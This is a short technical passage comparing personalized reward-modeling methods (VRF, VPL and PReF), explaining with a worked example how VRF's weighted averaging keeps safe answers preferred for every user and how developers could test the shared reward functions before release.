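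Unlike VPL, VRF ensures that if every shared reward function prefers a safe answer to a harmful one, every user's reward does too, because each user's reward is a weighted average of the shared functions. For example, if the safe answer leads by 3 on one function and by 0.5 on another, its lead for any user is between 0.5 and 3. PReF allows negative weights, so a user with a weight of −1 on the first function and 0 on the second would give the harmful answer a lead of 3.

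This protection depends on what the shared functions have learned. If enough people in the training data prefer harmful answers, one of the functions may learn to reward them, and a new user who makes similar choices would then receive a large weight on that function. Developers could test each function for this problem before release, which is practical with eight or twelve functions. VPL's latent can take infinitely many values, so developers could test only a sample of the rewards it might produce.
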